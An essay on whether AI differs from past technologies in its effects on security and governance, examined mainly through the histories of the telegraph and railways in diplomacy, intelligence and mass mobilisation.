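# Is AI an Exception Among Technologies That Changed Security and Governance?

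## What it would mean for AI to be an exception

Artificial intelligence (AI) is computer systems that do work that used to need a human mind, such as reading and writing text, recognising faces, writing software or planning a series of steps. Governments have had to adapt to powerful technologies before. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, the electric telegraph, the railway and the automobile each made it far cheaper to move messages, goods or people over long distances, and changed how states fight, police, spy and regulate. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether AI is the same kind of technology. The normal-technology view is that governments should understand and govern AI much as they did electricity or the car. The difference-in-kind view is that AI has properties no earlier technology had, so past experience is a poor guide.

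Whether AI is an exception affects what governments should do. If it is like earlier technologies, they mostly need to adapt existing courts, safety regulators, police forces and intelligence services. If it is not, those institutions may fail in ways that extra staff and a new statute won't fix, and governments will need bodies and powers that nobody has yet designed. A government that wrongly treats AI as an emergency takes powers it doesn't need and slows down useful work. The opposite mistake means discovering late that existing institutions are inadequate.

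*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) illustrates how much people's expectations and policy choices depend on what they compare AI with. Those who compare it with nuclear technology will want outside audits, incident reporting and export controls. Those who compare it with the Industrial Revolution will favor retraining, wage insurance and competition policy, while those who compare it with personal computers and the internet will expect a few dominant producers and very wide use. Makrehchi holds that all three comparisons apply at once. That may be right, but a government with limited money and attention still has to decide which measures to put in place first.

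### Larger, faster, or different in kind

"Exceptional" can mean that a technology has larger effects than others, arrives faster, or differs from them in kind. A technology can be exceptional in one of these senses but not the others.

The steam engine had enormous effects, but they came slowly. Thomas Newcomen built his pumping engine in 1712, and more than a century passed before steam railways carried passengers between cities. For most of that time, steam engines did jobs that water, wind and horses already did. The DVD player displaced the video cassette within about a decade, but it did the same job only somewhat better. The microscope was different in kind, since it showed people living things that nobody had known existed. But only a few investigators used it, and doctors didn't generally accept that bacteria cause disease until about two centuries after bacteria were first seen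 in the 1670s.

A technology's effect can be large but temporary. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, point out that an invention like the light bulb raises productivity growth only while people are adopting it. Once everybody has one, output per hour stays higher but grows no faster than before. The effect on growth lasts longer for general-purpose technologies, such as the dynamo, and for inventions in the method of invention, such as the microscope, which make research itself more productive. It is not yet clear which of these kinds generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) will turn out to be. In the later journal version, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) still call generative AI's effect on labour productivity uncertain.

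The term "general-purpose technology" comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*. Many sectors use such a technology as an input, it has room to keep improving, and its progress makes research and development more productive in those sectors. Their examples are steam engines, electric motors and semiconductors. *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, a 2025 OECD working paper, concludes that generative AI appears to have all of these traits. That supports the claim that AI's effects will be large, but it is weak evidence that AI differs in kind from earlier technologies, since steam and electricity had the same traits.

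Difference in kind is the hardest sense to define, and lawyers have probably given it the most thought. Some early scholars of internet law held that the internet was a separate sovereign that no existing legal system could govern. Judge Frank Easterbrook replied by comparing internet law to "the law of the horse". Legal disputes arise over horse sales, veterinary care and kicks, but they do not form a distinct body of law. Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, takes a middle position. He considers a technology exceptional when its mainstream adoption requires a systematic change to law or legal institutions to preserve, or if necessary replace, an existing balance of values. The railway is a candidate because it hastened the adoption of negligence as a measure of liability. Radio is another because the United States created a standalone commission for it.

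This is a sensible test for a legal scholar, but it is too easy to pass to show whether AI is an exception. If the railway passes, AI could pass too and still be the same kind of technology. To be an exception among technologies that forced institutions to change, AI would have to disrupt the process by which institutions changed.

Calo's discussion of the internet also shows that changes of degree, such as in size or speed, can cause trouble for institutions. He regards the internet's ability to connect distant people at low cost as largely a difference of degree, since people could already converse by post and telephone. Courts struggled with it anyway. One federal court had to decide whether plaintiffs could sue a California company in Pennsylvania because people there could open its website. It held that they could if the site was interactive, but not if it was passive. A large enough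 increase in speed might even amount to a difference in kind, if it left institutions no time to respond.

### Security, governance and the state

Security covers war, crime and espionage. Governance covers both how states use technologies to rule and how they regulate those technologies. A single invention usually leads to both, as the car led to police patrol cars and driving licences.

How well a state does either depends on its state capacity, meaning its practical ability to collect information, raise taxes, enforce law and carry out its decisions. Lindvall (2017) notes in *Technology and Politics* that income taxes and social benefits require good population records, and that most countries held no regular census before the middle of the nineteenth century. Debates about what governments should do were different when governments lacked the capacity to do many things.

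Scholars of war often ask about the offence-defence balance, which is how easily attackers succeed compared with defenders, given the technology both can use. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If the defender has spent 100 million and the attacker would have to spend 300 million, the ratio is three. Thieves and spies don't take territory, so the definition has to be looser for crime and espionage. The balance for a given technology can also change with investment. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, built simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that use undiscovered software flaws. In both, growing investment favours offence while spending is low and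 defence once spending is high enough.

Timing also depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology into regular use, which can lag far behind invention. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argued that this happens partly because the makers of a general-purpose technology and the firms that might use it struggle to forecast what the other will develop, so both tend to innovate too little and too late.

### What happens when distance gets cheaper

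The telegraph, the railway and the automobile affected security and government through the same process. First, moving people, goods or messages between two places becomes faster, cheaper and more predictable. Those with capital, organisation or official standing usually benefit before others do. Other people then exploit the gap between what the technology allows and what existing laws and agencies can handle. Finally, institutions respond by making new rules, creating new agencies or using the technology themselves.

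Lindvall illustrates the initial fall with the route from Vienna, the capital of the Habsburg empire, to Trieste, its main seaport about 500 kilometres away. A stagecoach covered about 104 kilometres in an eight-hour day, so the trip took at least five days. A courier who changed horses regularly could cover at most 250 kilometres a day, so a letter took two days. The full railway line between the cities opened in 1857, and by 1892 a passenger who left Vienna at 7.20 in the morning could reach Trieste at 8.42 that evening. The telegraph, which reached Austria in the late 1840s and early 1850s, carried a message in hours or even minutes.

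| Vienna to Trieste, about 500 km | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A traveller | At least 5 days by coach | About 13 hours by train |
| A short message | At least 2 days by courier | Hours or minutes by telegraph |

The train in that timetable averaged about 37 kilometres an hour, a little under three times the speed of the coach, so a good part of the time saved came from not stopping overnight. Messages sped up far more than travel did. A ministry could now send an order to Trieste and perhaps have a reply by lunchtime, when an official on the morning train would still be travelling.

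Lindvall observes that local authorities ran every school system in Western Europe until the 1870s, when a liberal government in Belgium tried to centralise its schools. His explanation is that, without railways and telegraphs, no national government could control distant places closely enough to run their schools. *Railroads and Reform* (Cermeño, Enflo and Lindvall, 2022) provides better evidence for this than timetables can. It compares Swedish localities and finds that a larger share of children attended permanent public schools where national school inspectors could travel by rail. A station near the schools made little difference unless the inspector's home district had one too, which is what one would expect if the inspector's travel explained the higher attendance.

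But anyone with a ticket can travel by rail. The Economic History Society's *Trains of thought* describes research, also on Sweden, which found that rail travel helped to spread grassroots movements pressing for democracy, including trade unions and temperance societies. Across Europe, *The train wrecks of modernization* found that railway building on average increased separatist mobilisation and secession, especially in countries with weak state capacity and regions with large ethnic minorities. Lines that extended the state's reach could reduce separatism, while lines that mainly connected places within a minority region could increase it.

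So the response may fail. The Habsburg empire had its railway to Trieste for six decades but still lost the city to Italy after the First World War, for reasons that had little to do with the railway.

This variety of outcomes also counts against technological determinism, the belief that a technology's own properties settle its social effects. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill brings a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill one of industrial capitalists. Determinist language is common in discussions of AI. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* argues that nearly every influential American who discusses AI describes it as an independent force, while specialists think of societies as shaping their technologies. Lindvall treats a state's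 adoption of a technology as a political choice, since a ruling party may well keep out a new tool that it expects to help its opponents. The process above requires only the weaker claim that making distance less of an obstacle changes what people and governments are able to do, while politics strongly influences what they then do.

### What a comparison with the past can prove

An argument from history to AI is only as good as the cause that the two cases share. For example, one could argue that the telegraph let ministries direct distant officials because it made orders easier to send, and that AI makes some other task easier on which a ministry's control depends. This argument identifies a cause, explains how it leads to the effect, and makes a prediction that could turn out false. Comparing AI to electricity because it will be everywhere, or to the telegraph because both alarmed the newspapers,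 supports no conclusion about policing or war.

AI is hard to compare with the railway because it mainly reduces the effort of mental work, which Makrehchi calls the cost of cognition, rather than the effort of covering distance. The two share a cause only if we describe it more abstractly, as something becoming easy that institutions had relied on being hard. A five-day coach journey used to protect a provincial town from its capital, and the labour of reading used to protect most private letters from the police. At this level of description, it's reasonable to expect that AI too will favour some actors early, open gaps and provoke a response. It is harder to predict how long the response will take or who will come out ahead. In the railway's case, those things depended on particulars such as the time it takes to lay track, and fewer of those particulars carry over as the shared cause becomes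 more abstract.

The inference can also fail if AI has some further property that blocks one of its steps. Institutions caught up with the railway partly because they had decades to do so, and partly because trains needed crews, whom the state could license, hire or arrest. Makrehchi proposes five signs that AI has left the familiar pattern. Simple forecasts of its performance would stop working. AI systems would materially improve their own training without human oversight. Harm would grow faster than audits and incident reports could contain it. Limits on computing power, energy and data would no longer constrain AI. Change would overwhelm labour markets, schools and law within months, when in the past they had years to adapt. These signs are more useful than another analogy because they concern conditions in the world. But Makrehchi sets no thresholds for them, so two observers could disagree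 about whether AI had met them in a given year.

The choice of cases can determine the conclusion before anyone has looked at the evidence. A writer can pick electricity to reassure readers or the atomic bomb to alarm them. Longer lists don't necessarily help, because survivors compile them and naturally include many cases of survival. Makrehchi lists seven upheavals, from the invention of writing to the internet, and concludes that new institutions eventually absorbed each shock. One of the seven is the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases between the hemispheres after 1492. European states and markets did absorb it, but the Aztec and Inca states were destroyed.

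A milder form of this complaint applies to the telegraph, the railway and the automobile. It is reasonable to group them because they share a cause, and choosing cases by their cause leaves the outcomes free to vary, as the railway's did in Sweden and in the separatist regions. But they are famous technologies, and much of the evidence about them comes from industrial states that were already fairly capable. One remedy is to look deliberately for cases that went the other way. *No True Scotland*, an essay that collects premodern societies whose technology took surprising paths, argues for a permissive rule about which cases to admit, because such cases show that more paths are possible than people assume. However, premodern societies share fewer conditions with the present, so each added case is weaker evidence. For AI, the most informative cases would be ones in which a technology made something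 easy that institutions had relied on being difficult, and the institutions did not recover.

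## The telegraph: orders, diplomacy and interception at a distance

Before the electric telegraph, generals, ambassadors and colonial governors had to make many important decisions themselves, because asking the capital for instructions took weeks or months. Governments had built their armies, embassies and empires around that delay. The telegraph removed most of the delay within a few decades, so it is a good test of how institutions cope when they depend on something being difficult and it becomes easy.

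### Messages without messengers

Before the telegraph, information moved only as fast as people could carry it, as Wheeler notes in *From Gutenberg to Google*. Beacon fires and pigeons were exceptions, but they could carry very little. A telegraph operator tapped a key to send pulses of current down a wire, and an operator at the far end turned the pulses back into letters. On a long route, clerks at several stations had to write the message out and send it on, so it took minutes or hours to arrive.

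In the early nineteenth century, the voyage from London to Bombay around the Cape of Good Hope took 117 days on average, according to Qatar Digital Library's *London to Basra in Twenty-Two Days*. Steamships and the short cut through Egypt made the journey much faster well before any telegraph line reached India. *Speed of Information Travel to London, 1798-1914* (2009) reports that news of an earthquake in western India took 153 days to reach London in 1819, while news of the massacre at Delhi took 46 days in 1857. The Delhi news still travelled at an average of only 3.8 miles an hour.

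The Heritage Site's *The British And The Electric Telegraph In India Part 3* reports that a telegraph line linked London and Karachi in 1865, but that it crossed several countries' systems and some telegrams took months to get through. Undersea cables were also unreliable, and only a quarter of the 11,364 miles that companies had laid worldwide by 1862 worked. A better route through the Red Sea opened in 1870. That June, John Pender, the chairman of the company that had laid the cable from Bombay to Suez, gave a party in London to demonstrate it. *1870 British - Indian Cable* reprints a newspaper account of the evening, in which a guest's greeting took nine minutes to reach her husband, the Viceroy of India, in the Himalayas.

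Ordinary customers had to wait longer. Clio-online reproduces a letter to *The Times* from December 1870, by a man who had to visit four London offices to send a telegram to Calcutta. One clerk told him that a cable had broken between Lisbon and Gibraltar and his message would take five or six days. The clerk at the fourth office, which used a land route through Persia, promised about three hours. The first commercial telegraphs were by then more than thirty years old, so ministries had decades to get used to the technology before it connected them dependably with India.

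### Command from the capital

In the Crimean War of 1853 to 1856, Britain and France fought Russia around the Black Sea. News of the Charge of the Light Brigade, in October 1854, took 17 days to reach London. The following April the British laid a cable across the Black Sea, and both governments could then reach their armies within hours. TheArticle's *How telegraphy reshaped international politics* describes how General Pélissier, the French commander, now had to listen to military advice from Napoleon III in Paris. The emperor wanted him to march inland and cut off Sebastopol, the Russian naval base. Pélissier preferred to assault the fortress and mostly kept to his own plan. Sebastopol fell in September. The telegraph let Napoleon send orders quickly, but he had no way to enforce them short of dismissing Pélissier.

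According to The Heritage Site's *The British And The Electric Telegraph in India Part 2*, John Lawrence, the British official who governed the Punjab, said after the Indian uprising of 1857 that the telegraph had saved India. On 11 May, as mutinous soldiers entered Delhi, signallers there telegraphed a warning to the north. Two days later, British officers at Lahore disarmed their Indian regiments before most of those soldiers knew what had happened at Delhi. The telegraph also helped the governor-general in Calcutta call for troops from other provinces, since exchanging messages with Bombay now took 12 hours instead of 30 days.

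Historians have doubted, with good reason, that the telegraph decided the outcome. The rebels soon cut the wires across large parts of northern India, so much of the fighting took place where no line worked. The warning was useful at Lahore because the officers had enough European soldiers to act on it, and the British later recruited heavily in the Punjab. London took no part in the first decisions because the news had to go by ship to Suez and then from Alexandria to Trieste, the nearest telegraph station. The telegraph gave the British in the Punjab a few days' start over the rebels, which may have mattered a great deal but would have achieved little without loyal troops.

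The historian Daniel Headrick argues that the communications network the British built to control India later helped to bring down their rule there. Indian merchants, newspapers and nationalist politicians could use the telegraph too. In Sweden, the railway similarly carried both school inspectors and organisers of protest movements.

### Whether speed made crises worse

Early enthusiasts expected the telegraph to prevent wars, because governments could clear up misunderstandings before they grew. George Wilson, a professor of technology at Edinburgh, wrote that "its mission is emphatically one of peace", as Anderson recounts in *Rare Opportunity or History Revisited* (2023).

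Nickles (2003), in *Under the Wire*, a study of the telegraph's effect on diplomacy, finds that statesmen tended to make more emotional decisions when disputes moved faster, and that public opinion often pushed them towards war when a crisis developed quickly. The most senior civil servant at the British Foreign Office complained that the telegraph tempted people to give immediate answers to questions they should have thought about. Sir Horace Rumbold, Britain's ambassador in Vienna, deplored "the telegraphic demoralisation of those who formerly had to act for themselves".

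The Trent affair of 1861 is the best-known evidence that slow messages helped keep the peace. During the American Civil War, a United States warship stopped the British mail steamer *Trent* off Cuba on 8 November and seized two envoys of the Confederacy, the breakaway southern states. The news reached Britain by ship on 25 November, because the first Atlantic cable had failed in 1858 after a month. A lasting one did not follow until 1866, as Hunt explains in *To Rule the Waves*. The British government ordered 10,000 regular soldiers to Canada and demanded an apology and the envoys' release, according to Emerging Civil War's *The Trent Affair’s Diplomatic Winners and Losers* (2021). Its instructions reached Washington in mid-December, and the British minister gave the Americans seven days to reply. Abraham Lincoln's cabinet met on Christmas Day to consider its answer, and the envoys sailed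 for England on 3 January. The U.S. State Department's *The Trent Affair* and Essential Civil War Curriculum's *The Trent Affair* both credit the delays with helping to avert a war.

They probably did help, but slow mail also made the crisis worse in some ways. The British minister in Washington had passed on a rumour that William Seward, the American secretary of state, had ordered the seizure. In his eventual reply, Seward denied that the captain had acted under orders. But Charles Francis Adams, who represented the United States in London, had no instructions, so he could not speak for his government while tempers there were at their worst. A working cable could have brought him the denial within a day. Half a century earlier, slow mail had contributed to an actual war. On 16 June 1812 the British government announced that it would suspend the trade restrictions that most angered the Americans.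 Congress declared war two days later, before the news could have reached Washington.

In the Ems affair of 1870, war followed a rapid exchange of messages. France objected when a relative of King Wilhelm I of Prussia became a candidate for the Spanish throne, and on 12 July the candidate's father withdrew his son's candidacy. The French then demanded a promise that the king would never allow it again. Wilhelm, who was staying at Ems, refused, and a long telegram describing the exchange went to his chief minister, Otto von Bismarck, in Berlin, with permission to publish. Bismarck first asked the generals whether the army was ready. Then he shortened the text so that it read like a snub and released it. Within two days the French government had decided on war.

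TheArticle suggests that peace might have held if messages had gone by letter. Bismarck would have had to travel to Ems, where the 73-year-old king, who had no appetite for glory, would have made sure that the answer was polite. This is plausible, but it gives too much weight to speed, because Bismarck was willing to fight and people at the French court wanted to humiliate Prussia. The telegraph let Bismarck act before the king could reconsider, but it did not cause the war.

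Sometimes only one side in a dispute had access to a telegraph. In 1898 French and British expeditions met at Fashoda, on the upper Nile, and both claimed it. The British commander, Kitchener, could reach a telegraph line to London, while the French commander, Marchand, had no quick way to report home. Kitchener wired that Marchand was short of ammunition and supplies and anxious to leave. According to TheArticle, none of this was true, but it was the only account Paris had, and the French government backed down. If Marchand had been able to send the newspapers daily reports of his stand, French public opinion might have kept the government from backing down.

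In the July 1914 crisis, speed mattered much more after Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia than before it. Austria-Hungary took more than three weeks after the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand to send the ultimatum, and Steury (2004), in a review of Nickles also titled *Under the Wire*, concludes that speed was not the issue. But the ultimatum gave Serbia only 48 hours to reply, and a week later Germany gave Russia twelve. In 1861, the British had allowed Washington seven days. The other powers could barely consult one another by telegraph within the 1914 deadlines, and could not have done so at all by post. Railway timetables for mobilising armies added to the pressure.

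These crises differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of speed. Lincoln was already fighting one war and badly wanted to avoid a second, whereas Bismarck had checked that his army was ready. Still, the telegraph seems to have removed a delay that nobody had designed. Governments that wanted peace now had to create the delay themselves, as Seward did by stalling the British minister for as long as he could. A government that wanted a confrontation could bring it about before others had time to object.

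### Control of the network

People abused telegraph networks even before they were electric. From the 1790s the French state ran an optical telegraph, a chain of towers with jointed arms. The operator in each tower watched the previous one through a telescope and copied its signals. The state reserved the system for official messages. In 1834 the brothers François and Joseph Blanc, who traded government bonds in Bordeaux, began to bribe an operator at Tours. When bond prices in Paris moved sharply, he slipped an extra signal into an official message and followed it with the sign for an error, so that clerks would later remove it. An accomplice near Bordeaux watched for the extra signal, and for about two years the brothers used it to trade before the mail coach arrived with the prices.

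When the case came to trial in 1837, no law forbade private use of the telegraph, and the brothers had to pay only court costs. The same year, France made it a crime to send signals from place to place without the government's permission. The state thus closed the gap soon after it came to light, but it also took a monopoly over fast communication, which was much more than it needed to stop a fraud. When the electric telegraph arrived, the French government already had the legal power to control it.

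Power between countries depended on who owned the undersea cables. *Submarine Telegraph Cables* (Headrick and Griset, 2001) traces Britain's early near-monopoly to its advanced industry, its wealthy capital market, and a merchant fleet and empire that supplied customers. In 1908 British firms still owned 56.2 percent of the world's cable network, against 19.5 percent for American firms and 9.4 percent for French ones (Headrick, *Radio Versus Cable*). Many foreign cables also passed through Britain or its colonies. Station staff handled the text of every telegram, so a government with authority over a station could copy a message, hold it back or refuse it. Britain first used this power during the Boer War of 1899 to 1902. France and Germany tried to build rival networks, but cables were expensive, and British ships could cut them in a war.

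Within hours of declaring war in August 1914, Britain sent a ship to cut the German cables in the English Channel. This slowed Germany's messages and forced the Germans to use routes on which the British could listen. In *The Invisible Weapon*, Headrick (1992) argues that telecommunication gives people options without dictating what they do, and that cables which served peace in quiet times became weapons in war.

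One of those routes carried the Zimmermann telegram. In January 1917 Arthur Zimmermann, the German foreign minister, sent his ambassador in Washington a proposal to pass on to Mexico. Under it, Mexico would join Germany if the United States entered the war, and would recover Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. The telegram travelled over a line that the US State Department had lent Germany for peace negotiations. That line ran through British-controlled cables, and British naval codebreakers copied and deciphered the message.

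Admiral Reginald Hall, who ran the codebreaking, then had to show the Americans the telegram without revealing that he was reading their diplomatic traffic too. His agents obtained a second copy in Mexico City, which gave him a cover story. The news broke on 1 March, and the United States declared war in early April. Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare had already made that likely, so the telegram probably hastened the decision more than it caused it. Steury thinks one could almost trace the modern intelligence service to the telegraph. A clerk could copy thousands of telegrams without the senders finding out, while spies had always found it hard to open a courier's bag unnoticed.

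Britain's dominance lasted only as long as its rivals had no good alternative to cables. France and the United States invested heavily in long-distance radio, and by 1923 their high-powered stations totalled 3,150 and 3,400 kilowatts respectively, compared with 700 for the British Empire. From 1924 shortwave radio made the cables look far too expensive, since a shortwave transmitter cost a twentieth as much as a long-wave station with the same reach. But anyone could listen to radio, so Britain kept its cables, including some that carried hardly any traffic, at an estimated cost of 2.5 million dollars a year. Headrick notes that this was a heavy burden on the company that ran them, but in the Second World War Britain's cable messages stayed secret while the Allies regularly read German and Japanese radio traffic.

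### Owners and international rules

Most European governments ran the telegraph themselves. In the United States, Congress paid for Samuel Morse's first line, which opened in 1844, but declined to buy his patent. Morse licensed it to regional companies, and the first private line, between Philadelphia and New York, opened in January 1846. *A Web Around the World, Part 2* (2022) describes this as an early form of a difference between European and American communications that more or less persists today. Britain is a partial exception, because private companies built its inland telegraph and the Post Office took it over only in 1870, after years of complaints about prices.

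Many people in the United States at first saw the telegraph as a defence against monopoly, but within a few decades a single company, Western Union, dominated it. Anderson describes the campaign for nationalisation that followed, which failed. Americans therefore had to worry mainly about a private company overcharging them or controlling the news, whereas in much of Europe government ministries delivered telegrams and could read them.

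International rules came fairly early. At first, lines often stopped at a border, where a clerk wrote out each message and handed it to a colleague from the other country. Neighbouring states then signed agreements to link their lines, and in May 1865 delegates from twenty states founded the International Telegraph Union in Paris. They adopted Morse's equipment for international lines and a common currency unit for charges, with one standard price between any two countries. They recognised everybody's right to send international telegrams and promised to keep the contents secret. But each government could stop any private message it thought dangerous to the state or contrary to law, public order or decency, and could suspend the service altogether.

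Members agreed easily because each gained from connecting its lines to the others' and gave up nothing it valued highly. Most also owned their networks, so the officials who signed could keep their promises. Britain joined only after nationalising its private lines, and the United States stayed out for decades. Reformers who wanted cheap telegrams worldwide made little progress because profit-seeking private companies owned most of the undersea lines, and governments had little wish to force them to cut prices.

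Governments agreed to much less on security. In 1884 they signed a convention to protect undersea cables, but one of its articles left countries at war free to act as they liked, so the British ship that cut Germany's cables in 1914 did not violate it. The telegraph union is therefore an encouraging precedent for technical standards, but a poor one for any AI agreement that would require states to restrain themselves.

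### The people at each end

The telegraph differs most clearly from AI in that it only moved messages. People still had to decide what to say, encipher it, send it, decipher it and act on it. Telegraph companies also depended on boys to deliver telegrams, and Western Union employed more child workers than any other organisation in the United States. The work grew so much that diplomacy, which had once left plenty of free time, became more than a full-time job. Steury also doubts that ambassadors lost as much independence as they complained of, since few governments would ignore the advice of a senior envoy on the spot.

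Clerks sometimes made mistakes that mattered, and the crisis of 1870 became public partly because of one. A Spanish envoy who had been negotiating secretly with the Prussian king's relative telegraphed that he would be back in Madrid by 26 June, in time for parliament to approve the new king before it adjourned on 1 July. A cipher clerk wrote 9 July instead of 26 June. Parliament adjourned for the summer, the envoy had to explain why he needed it back, and the French found out before Spain could present them with a finished deal.

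People also decided whether to use the telegraph at all. In 1866 Seward sent an enciphered telegram to France by the new Atlantic cable and was horrified to learn that it had cost $19,540.50. Prices later fell, but officials remained careful about the expense. On 13 July 1914 Frank Mallett, the American vice-consul general in Budapest, sent his warnings of war by letter because his superiors had told him to save money. The letter reached Washington on 27 July, the day before Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia.

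Even the Zimmermann telegram's effect depended on what people did once it was public. Many Americans suspected it was a forgery, and Zimmermann could have encouraged that suspicion by denying he had sent it. Instead he confirmed at a press conference that it was genuine.

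## Railways: mass armies and the reach of the state

A telegram could order an army to move, but before the railway the soldiers still had to walk, and wagons had to carry their supplies. *Prussian Absorption of U.S. Lessons in the Military Uses of Railroads* (Kelley, 2022) describes a typical supply wagon of the 1860s, which six mules pulled at 15 miles a day with a two-ton load, half of it fodder. Even in good conditions an army could carry only about ten days' supplies, so a large army had to take food from the land it crossed and move on when the food ran out. A freight train of the period could pull 150 tons at about five times the wagon's speed.

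Within a few decades of the first railways, states could gather soldiers at a frontier much faster than before, but they took far longer to learn how to feed an army beyond where the tracks ended.

### Mobilisation by rail

Prussia, the strongest of the north German states, became the model for mobilisation by rail, although its generals were slow to take an interest. According to an 1836 pamphlet, an army corps would need 20 days to cover 52 miles by train and only 16 on foot, because early trains carried so little. In 1850 Prussia called up half a million troops to intimidate Austria and sent them to the border by rail without detailed plans. Units lost their equipment, men and supplies piled up at the stations, and battalions arrived to find nothing to eat. Austria's own troop trains ran smoothly in the same crisis, which convinced the Prussians that their planning was at fault.

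Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, had sat on the board of a railway company and invested his savings in it. Under him, mobilisation became a fixed sequence. The order reached the troops by telegraph in one day, where couriers had needed five. Reservists joined their units in their own corps district. The general staff's railway section, which Moltke set up in 1864, had already drawn up a timetable that reserved each train for a particular battalion, squadron or battery, so that men, horses and guns arrived together. The war ministry required railway carriages to have removable benches, which made them quick to convert for army use. On each line, an army officer and a railway official jointly ran the traffic.

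One line running eight trains a day could bring a corps of about 30,000 men and its equipment to the border in two weeks. The troops got out at the railhead, the last station the army could use, and marched from there. Horse-drawn wagons were supposed to follow with food and ammunition, and planners estimated that one road could supply about one corps.

How quickly a country could assemble its army therefore depended heavily on how many lines it had to the frontier. In the war of 1866 between Prussia and Austria, Prussia had five lines to the border of Bohemia, now the western part of the Czech Republic, and Austria had one. Moltke estimated that he could concentrate his army in 25 days, while the Austrians would need 45 to assemble 200,000 men. The Austrian government added to the delay by keeping soldiers away from their home provinces because it feared revolts among its many peoples. Men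 had to travel long distances to join their regiments. Although Austria began to mobilise three weeks before Prussia, it lost the initiative.

### Beyond the railhead

According to HistoryNet, nearly 200,000 Prussian troops and 55,000 horses went to the front by rail in 1866, but the system then broke down. The plan assigned nobody to unload supplies, and Moltke had taken his railway expert into the field, which left nobody in Berlin to control the traffic. Contractors kept sending goods, the railways kept delivering them, and empty wagons blocked full ones. One army's bread came from bakeries in Berlin and went bad at the border. By the end of the seven-week campaign, 18,000 tons of provisions had spoiled. The Prussians had only two main roads for an invading force of about 250,000, and each detachment meant to repair and extend the railways had little more than 100 men and four wagons.

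Prussia won anyway, at Königgrätz on 3 July. Many of its soldiers fought that day without having eaten, which may be one reason Moltke ordered a day of rest instead of pursuing the Austrians. Each Prussian infantryman fired an average of seven cartridges in the whole campaign, so the ammunition they carried was enough. If Austria had fought on, the supply failure could have made Prussia lose the war.

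Four years later Prussia and its German allies fought France. The king ordered mobilisation on 15 July 1870, and 19 days later 380,000 men were ready near the French border. Weapons and Warfare counts nine railway lines serving them, six for Prussia and three for the south German states. Moltke again gave soldiers priority over supplies. He had expected to fight near the frontier, close to his own railways, but the French did so badly that the Germans were soon marching on Paris, far from their railheads. Geographical Imaginations' *War and distance* recounts that they foraged for food and bought it from local people.

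Martin van Creveld, a historian of military supply, therefore doubted that railways had been as decisive as they are reputed to be. Trains brought the German armies to their starting positions, but neither campaign depended on them much after that. Weapons and Warfare quotes his judgement that the French railways of 1870 were better than the German ones "on practically every account". France still lost, partly because it had arranged their use poorly.

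Van Creveld may understate how much it matters to arrive first. In 1866 the Austrians could oppose the Prussians at the border with only a fraction of their army, and they suffered 30,000 casualties in the early defeats that followed. The supply failures also came more from poor organisation than from the technology. In the American Civil War, which ended in 1865, the Union used railways to supply its army on the long advance to Atlanta. Its railway construction corps had 777 men, several times as many as a Prussian detachment. Moltke read the American director's report in the spring of 1866, too late to create more than a small version of the corps. Kelley argues that the quick victory over Austria convinced the Prussian staff that its priorities were right, and that the staff repeated many of the same mistakes in 1870.

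By 1914 armies could no longer do without trains. Book and Sword's *Some Thoughts on van Creveld's "Supplying War"* explains that the German army invading France that year could still take most of its food from the countryside, but not its artillery shells. In 1870 ammunition had made up less than one percent of an army's supplies.

### Did railways create the mass army?

Many historians trace the mass army to the French Revolution, particularly the *levée en masse* of 1793, a decree that called on the whole nation to serve. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) tested that explanation against one based on the railway. They collected figures on the armed forces of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 and focused on their years at war.

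| Century | Average forces in wartime | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Their method compares each country with itself over time, so lasting differences between countries such as Russia and the Netherlands don't distort the result. After 1859, when France became the first country to make major use of railways in a war, the powers fielded about 2 million more men on average, and the share of the population under arms rose by about two percentage points. They found no clear change in either figure after 1789, the year of the French Revolution. After 1970, when accurate cruise missiles became practical, forces shrank by about 1.2 million.

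Much else changed around those dates, so Onorato and colleagues added the length of each country's railway track to the calculation. Each additional 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more men under arms in wartime, or 32,000 to 35,000 after allowing for population, income, literacy, democracy and long-term trends. With track included, most of the jump after 1859 disappeared, as expected if railways caused it.

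The link between railways and large armies could run the other way, since governments that wanted large armies might have built more railways. Onorato and colleagues answer this objection with Bogart's research on the years 1860 to 1912, which found that governments under military threat tended to nationalise railways and influence their routes, but seldom built more of them. Private owners still held 74 percent of the track in his sample of countries in 1900. Onorato and colleagues also compare the British army with the British navy, which had much less use for trains. Between 1813 and 1917 the navy grew by a little more than 150 percent and the army by 1,231 percent. This comparison is weaker evidence, because Britain had many other reasons to send so many soldiers to the trenches in France.

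The evidence that railways made larger armies possible is good, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In a wider sample of 60 countries since 1816, an additional 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with only about 7,000 to 11,000 more men under arms. The timing also fits poorly, since the average share of the population under arms was no higher in the nineteenth century than in the seventeenth. Britain is the only power with a long enough unbroken series for a separate test, and the break in that series comes in 1914 instead of 1859. The later date fits van Creveld's view that armies came to depend on railways late, and suggests that mass armies needed the factories of 1914 as well as the trains.

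The French figures suggest that the Revolution played a smaller role than one might expect. France had 732,000 men under arms in 1794, about twice its previous peak, but by 1918 it had 6.6 times as many as Napoleon had in 1812. HistoryNet defends the older explanation by arguing that the *levée en masse*, though incomplete and temporary, established the idea of public service organised by government, which nineteenth-century bureaucracies then learned to put into practice. Both explanations may be right. Onorato and colleagues use literacy as a rough measure of nationalism, since states taught national loyalty in schools, and find that higher literacy went with larger forces mainly where the railway network was extensive.

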